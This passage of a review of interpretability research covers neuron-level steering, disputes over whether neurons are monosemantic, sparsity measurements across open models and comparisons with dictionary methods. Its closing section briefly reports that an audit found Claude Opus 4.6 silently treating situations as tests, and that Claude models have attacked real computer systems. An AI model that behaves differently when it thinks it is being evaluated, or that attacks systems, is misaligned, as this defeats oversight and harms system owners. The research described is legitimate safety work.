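Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". The researchers chose each group's steering strength from a range of −4 to 4 times its normal activation, so some successful edits were well outside the natural range. The neuron descriptions, which concern when a neuron is active, sometimes didn't match the group names well. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the description of a "say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un".

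A single "say a capital" neuron gave a clearer result. The researchers multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 across 50 questions about state capitals. For most questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". General disruption is an unlikely explanation, because the edit is much milder than a negative clamp and the model still gave a related answer.

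The circuit is still hard to use. The researchers had to discard more than 90% of the neurons to get a readable diagram, and they say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Goodfire's case for neurons

Goodfire made a broader claim about neurons in October 2026. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

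Better tools and newer models may explain much of the difference, but the figure also depends on what counts as one role. A neuron for the Titanic is also weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata attributes most such mixtures to how neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". On this account, a neuron's roles are related through its history, whereas superposition could combine unrelated roles.

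*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. In each layer, the researchers kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

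For each neuron, they also traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones it affects in different contexts, then clustered these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

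- A language model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- The researchers replaced the neuron's strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.
- A language model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

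The first test is fairly easy, because random text seldom resembles a neuron's usual subject. A description of "US states" could still do well when the correct one was "Colorado". The second test measures how much of a unit's effect the description accounts for, which is closer to the test that Bricken and colleagues considered too demanding in 2023. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.10, and the best possible replacement would undo 0.08 of that. Replacements based on the descriptions would then undo about 0.058. The result covers only strong activations, where neurons have most of their influence.

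### Sparsity in other models

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model. On the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, fixing the rise in loss at 2.9% and counting how many neurons each model had to keep. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose in every family of ordinary, non-expert models:

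| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Explaining a prediction neuron by neuron means accounting for each neuron involved. A prediction in a larger model involves more neurons, though a smaller share of the total, so by this measure larger models are harder to explain.

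Goodfire also left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. Counting that expert's neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons in Goodfire's test, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert processes only the tokens the router sends it. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. No one has yet run this check on Goodfire's model, and its router depends less on which token it receives, so the result may differ.

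The choice of text matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions would hold on unusual input, such as gibberish, prompts that try to bypass a model's safeguards, or patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A description that works on ordinary text could fail in the situations where people most want an explanation.

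### What a neuron adds to the output

Most of the older evidence against neurons as units of interpretation concerned the text that activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's Fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. Their main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". The automatic description of its activations doesn't mention that word, and judged by the two texts alone, the neuron would look like a typical polysemantic one.

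The conclusion changes because the output vector $w$ is the same whatever text activates the neuron. The John neuron acts through negative activations, which add positive multiples of $-w$. Suppose each unit of $-w$ raises the logit of "John" by 0.5. If the activation is −3 on the password prompt and −2 on the Gospel prompt, the neuron raises the logit by 1.5 and 1.0 respectively. The two prompts have little in common except the next word, but that is enough to make a shared neuron useful in a model trained to predict the next word.

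Cammarata describes a similar mistake with the Titanic neuron. Some of its supposedly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", but the labelling tool had used only the preceding text.

Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) had introduced in July. A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change. Here it describes how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the model's later activations. The J-lens averages these matrices over many token positions to get one matrix per layer, which is used to turn a vector at that layer into a list of words. Unlike logit weights, the J-lens also includes the vector's average effect through later layers.

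In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could promote one concept through its positive pole and an unrelated one through its negative pole without counting as a mixture, because it would not add both at once.

Some of the consistency is also automatic, since a pole can only push the stream in one direction, but the finding also shows that this direction usually has a single recognisable theme. Later layers could still use the same push differently in different contexts, and an average over contexts can hide that. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that the average is also noisy because some positions corrupt it. They got more reliable readings by grouping similar activations and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings.

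The 2023 comparison by Bricken and colleagues also tested outputs, and neurons did worse there too. But Claude had to use a written label to predict which tokens a neuron promotes. If the label didn't describe a common theme in the text that activates the neuron, Claude could fail even when the promoted tokens had one. The model also had only 512 neurons, so each may have been more mixed than a neuron in a large model.

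Shone and Dunlap examined two other objections. The first is that layers might represent concepts differently, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. The second is that facts are spread over many neurons. Their results supported this, since they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so a researcher can still interpret how the model recalls it. Ablating the neurons one at a time would miss much of their combined effect, as it does with redundant features.

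In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers chose neurons by both their activations and outputs, then tested them on practical tasks in open models. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered the models about as well as trained methods. This fits Arad and colleagues' finding that SAE features steer better when researchers select them by their effect on the output.

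### What dictionaries still offer

The strongest argument for dictionaries concerns the residual stream, which has no neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, but they all write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors have to overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects such compression in the stream but not among the neurons, partly because superposition in both places would cause too much interference and partly because the stream has much more to compress. If this is right, the success of neurons inside the MLPs is little evidence of whether researchers need a dictionary for the stream.

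A residual-stream feature describes the sum of what earlier layers have written, including the attention layers. The California feature in the "Sacramento" example is a single number halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Describing the same information with neurons might mean adding up small contributions from many layers, and would still leave out whatever attention had brought in from other positions. This may be why most of the sampled features in that model had no matching neuron.

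Dictionaries can also give shorter descriptions. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 features per token, while Gemma 3 27B needed 286,000 neurons per token, or about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the SAEs left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, while the neuron count allows only a small rise in loss. Goodfire's model needed 320 expert neurons per layer, close to the SAE figure, but that count excludes the shared expert. A fair comparison would count the units needed for the same accuracy in the same model. The agreement benchmark comes closest to this, and neurons and SAE features tied on it.

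Arora and colleagues therefore recommend that new dictionary methods include neurons as a baseline. Neurons require no additional training, leave no reconstruction error and don't change with a random seed.

### Current practice in laboratories

Laboratories have meanwhile moved towards tools that don't require a full list of a model's parts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) described how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate safety problems. Anthropic now also uses natural language autoencoders, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Training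 rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked important findings by other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from breaking models into interpretable components to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their output reveals less about how they reached an answer. Another is the growing need to investigate unwanted behaviour, including attacks by Claude models on real computer systems.
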